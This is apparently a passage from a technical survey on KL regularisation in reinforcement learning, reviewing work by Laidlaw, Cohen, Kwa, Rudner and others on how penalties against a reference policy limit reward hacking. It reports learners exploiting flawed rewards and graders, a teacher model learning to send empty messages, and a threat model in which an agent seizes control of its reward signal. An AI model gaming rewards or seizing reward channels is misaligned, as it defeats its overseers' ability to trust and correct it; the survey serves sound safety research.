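The most common way to enforce this closeness is *KL regularisation*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The programmer chooses a *reference policy* $\pi_0$, often a network cloned from demonstrations, and subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step. The learner then maximises

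$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the *nat*.

Suppose a car in a queue can stay in its lane or drive along the hard shoulder, and the reference policy uses the shoulder 1% of the time. A learner that uses the shoulder half the time has a divergence of $0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.01)\approx1.6$ nats. One that always uses it has a divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats. If the reference policy never used the shoulder, both divergences would be infinite.

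Suppose a flawed reward gives 1 for the shoulder and 0 for the lane. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It uses the shoulder 2.7% of the time with $\beta=1$, 60% with $\beta=0.2$ and 99.6% with $\beta=0.1$. The penalty keeps the learner close to the reference only if the penalty is large compared with the reward at stake.

A trajectory filter compares paths, whereas KL regularisation compares action probabilities in each state the learner reaches. Suppose the delivery robot passes the pillar on the right, which the reference policy does in 1% of runs. Turning right adds 4.6 nats of KL divergence, and the rest of the route adds none as long as the reference policy would also carry on from there. But the robot's DTW distance from a demonstration that passes on the left keeps growing until the paths rejoin.

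### Similar actions, different outcomes

The opposite case, in which small changes in a policy's actions lead to a large change in outcome, is more dangerous. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. The learner gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

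Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared the usual penalty with a penalty on differences in *occupancy*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They estimated these differences with a discriminator, much as GAIL does. The table shows the true reward, which the learners had no access to. Values closer to zero are better, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | $\chi^2$ on occupancy |
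|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |

Every penalty prevented the disastrous results in the "no penalty" column. The usual penalty also improved on the reference policy in the traffic task, but not in the other two. The results are medians over five seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Finding that strength requires the true reward, which a designer with a flawed reward doesn't have.

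The $\chi^2$ divergence in the last column has a guarantee behind it. If $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancies of the learner and the reference policy, it is the average of $\mu/\mu_0-1$ over the learner's own states and actions. Let $r$ now stand for the correlation between the flawed and the true reward under the reference policy. With both rewards in units of their standard deviation there,

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\text{apparent gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

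With $r=0.8$, an apparent gain of 1 and $\chi^2=1$, the true gain is at least $(1-0.6)/0.8=0.5$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with few exceptions, penalties on action probabilities cannot give such a guarantee in general. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers one question, but not for an agent that acts over many turns.

Occupancy penalties still need a reference policy that isn't too far from the best behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that, in tests with a fixed safe policy over ten seeds, often no penalty strength both stopped the hacking and let the learner improve.

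KL has another weakness, even when applied to occupancy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers rewards whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not very rare. Suppose the reference policy has one chance in $10^{12}$ of producing an output that wrongly receives a reward of a million. A learner that raises this chance to one in 100,000 gains 10 points of reward on average, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about $10^{-5}\ln 10^7\approx0.00016$ nats, whereas its $\chi^2$ divergence is about 100. The learner can therefore collect a large reward under a tight KL limit while being no more useful than the reference policy.

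If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty does improve true quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. For one of them, the highest-scoring text they could find was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only 0.026. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice.

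### An imitator can't rule out what it has never seen

The reference policy is usually only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this undermines the safety case. (This is a different Cohen from the one behind Gromov DTW.)

A learner can stay close to a model that fits the human well and still diverge greatly from the human. Suppose the human in the queue never uses the hard shoulder, but a model trained on the recordings gives it a 1% chance. Training minimises the divergence of the human from the model, which is only $-\ln0.99\approx0.01$ nats, so the model looks excellent. A learner that copies the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human, because it sometimes does what the human never does.

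A better model of the human wouldn't necessarily solve this. In an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated predictor should be uncertain about what the human would do, so it should give some probability to many acts the human would reject. An agent trained to maximize reward can then learn to take one of these acts often.

The theorem applies this argument to an ideal imitator that considers every computable predictor of human behaviour. A predictor whose program is $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, and the imitator updates the weights on the recordings by Bayes' rule. Suppose no recording contains a purple traffic light. Every predictor of human driving has a twin that makes the same predictions until the first purple light, and from then on predicts whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. The recordings fit both equally well, so if the twin's program is $\Delta$ bits longer,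 it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. A learner that behaves like the twins after the purple light therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most $\Delta$ bits.

The extra program needs enough bits to describe the reward, the triggering event and a target for the search, plus a small constant. If that takes 100 bits, the learner's total penalty is at most 69 nats, whether it runs for another thousand steps or another billion. More recordings help very little. They include more of the simplest events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

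The proof thus assumes an ideal imitator that nobody could build, and a reward and an unprecedented event that are both simple to describe. The result implies danger only if the learner is also capable enough to find the high-reward policy and nearly maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. A strict enough limit on divergence over the agent's lifetime could still exclude the policy in the theorem.

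Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL is the wrong measure. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, would be worse. Even if the imitator were perfect, a 1% limit would let the learner spend nearly 1% of cases doing something the human never does. Under KL, the penalty for doing so would be infinite. They also don't blame imitation by itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival. On this view, the danger comes from optimising a reward on top of imitation.

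### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. The teacher was rewarded for the positive sentiment of the student's replies, which another model scored from 0 to 1. The researchers built the teacher's network so that its total divergence from the reference policy, which was also unmodified Mixtral, couldn't exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation, or less than 0.08 nats per token.

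With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These led the student to send empty replies, which count as neutral and earn a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the remaining budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more rewards. With a budget of 10 nats, it managed to keep sending empty messages only part of the time.

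GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose unmodified Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. If a policy that always fell silent were 10 nats from Mixtral, Mixtral itself would fall silent in about one conversation in 22,000, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that real teachers behave like this even that often, so the teacher was probably further from real people than from Mixtral, which served as the model of them.

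Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat budget. A low average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has stayed normal.

The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had learned too little. It supports the claim that a learner can push an imitator into a simple, unnatural pattern while diverging little from the imitator's own predictions. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that language models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in the text.

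### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Their remedy is an imitator that is pessimistic about every action, a design described earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator keeps a set of the most credible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three predictors give staying in the lane probabilities of 90%, 80% and 100%, and using the shoulder probabilities of 10%, 20% and 0%. The imitator then stays in the lane with probability 80%, never uses the shoulder, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 20%.

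If one of the three describes the real human correctly, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the human would. The learner's divergence from the human is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so limiting the second also limits the first. The probability of a request for help tends to zero over time.

Goel and colleagues' validators follow a similar idea, stopping a learner when they disagree with its driver. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes another related method, which combines the output probabilities of several models and abstains when they overlap too little. Nobody has a practical version of the pessimistic imitator itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they wouldn't rely on an ensemble where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all its members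 might miss the same possibility.

Even a perfect version would restrict what the agent can achieve. Commenters in a thread on the forum LessWrong, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objected that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognising every step towards it as something they might have done. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach may limit superhuman performance.

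### The reference policy can also be too certain

Robot policies cloned from a few demonstrations often have the opposite fault and vary their actions too little in unfamiliar states. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied reference policies that output a normal distribution over actions, with a mean $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The mean is a guess far from the demonstrations, so $\sigma_0$ should be large there, but in the trained networks it shrank towards zero.

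If the learner's distribution has mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma_0$ as the trusted policy's, the divergence is $(\mu-\mu_0)^2/2\sigma_0^2$. A difference of 0.1 between the means gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when $\sigma_0=0.1$, but 50 when $\sigma_0=0.01$ and 5,000 when $\sigma_0=0.001$. When $\sigma_0$ is this small, the penalty outweighs the reward and pulls the learner towards a bad guess in the states where it needs to find a recovery. The gradients that update the network also explode. In a test with the mean held fixed, smaller variances slowed learning or prevented it, and the smallest ones caused numerical overflow.

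Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the learner reached 90% success within 100,000 steps, while the best earlier method needed four times as many. To isolate the cause, they gave several reference policies the same mean and varied only the method of estimating the variance. Success reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process but never exceeded 20% with neural-network estimates, including ensembles, even though these had a minimum variance. Using the Gaussian process made training on HalfCheetah about a third slower with 1,000 data points and nearly four times slower with 15,000.

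The more recent *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also widens the reference policy, by training the cloned policy to vary its actions more where demonstrations are scarce. Reinforcement learning applied afterward worked better on simulated and real robots, and the cloned policy itself performed no worse.

This is hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' warning. Suppose an expert visited a state three times and never chose action B. Plain cloning gives B a probability of zero, so a KL penalty forbids it. A Bayesian estimate that starts with no preference between two actions gives B a probability of $1/5$, so always choosing it incurs a penalty of only 1.6 nats. This helps if B is a recovery that the expert would sometimes use, but it is dangerous if B leads into the ditch. Three visits are too few to distinguish these cases. A learner with a correct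 reward will find out which one it faces, so widening the cloned distribution suits robots in simulators better than agents whose reward nobody trusts.

### How KL penalties perform in current systems

Current networks are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and in practice KL penalties often stop reward hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained on coding tasks without a KL penalty exploited flaws in the grader 49.8% of the time. Adding the penalty reduced this to zero, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training, so the penalty had also blocked most of the useful learning.

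Training a model on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off when trying to prevent this. A KL penalty for diverging from the original model largely prevented the harm, but it hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour.

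*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate apps and websites, scores on recorded steps predicted success in live use better when training included a small KL penalty. The correlation was 0.63 without the penalty, compared with 0.76 over all the models together. Staying near the recordings seems to narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results.

Whether a KL penalty is needed also depends on the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary learned reward with one that scores unfamiliar answers cautiously. The penalty helped a great deal with the ordinary reward, but with the cautious one, training went better without it.

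Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with KL regularisation. That has since become less certain. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but notes that several other training recipes have dropped it. The paper's own method periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the learner. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), $k$ rounds of training with these replacements have, in theory, the same optimum as a penalty $k$ times weaker, although the true reward in its experiments was higher than this predicts. After a few replacements, the penalty keeps the learner close to its own recent behaviour, which nobody may have checked.

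None of these experiments tests the theorem, since none involves a learner capable of the long-range planning it assumes. They do show that the penalty already limits how much ordinary systems improve.

### What applies to trajectory filters

The theorem's central step doesn't apply to a filter with a fixed threshold on distance to actual recordings, because such a filter doesn't assign unseen behaviour a small probability that a learner could amplify. If the state includes the colour of the light, every state after the first purple light is far from the recordings, so the filter stops the run. It acts much like the pessimistic imitator and has the same drawback of stopping often. But if the state omits the colour, the new situation looks familiar. DEFENDER's relative test offers less protection because it can let unfamiliar runs continue. Discriminators and learned densities also make predictions,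 and like Rudner and colleagues' reference policies, they can be confidently wrong away from the data.

Filters are also better than KL at catching rare, extreme behaviour. KL is an average over everything the learner might do, so one disastrous run in 100,000 barely changes it. A filter scores each run separately and can reject that one if its path looks unusual. It could also detect the falling insulin doses by their effect, as long as it compares glucose levels and not just actions.

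The silent teacher is similar to the robot that stalls on the demonstrated path, which DTW does not penalize. In both cases, the learner will learn to do nothing if the reward permits it. The problem with replacing the reference policy also applies to T²VLA, which imitates its own runs.

One LessWrong commenter suggested checking that behaviour looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. For a robot, this could mean combining a KL penalty on its actions with a distance limit on its path. The penalty would discourage strange actions whose effects haven't yet shown up in the path, and the limit would catch small deviations that add up.
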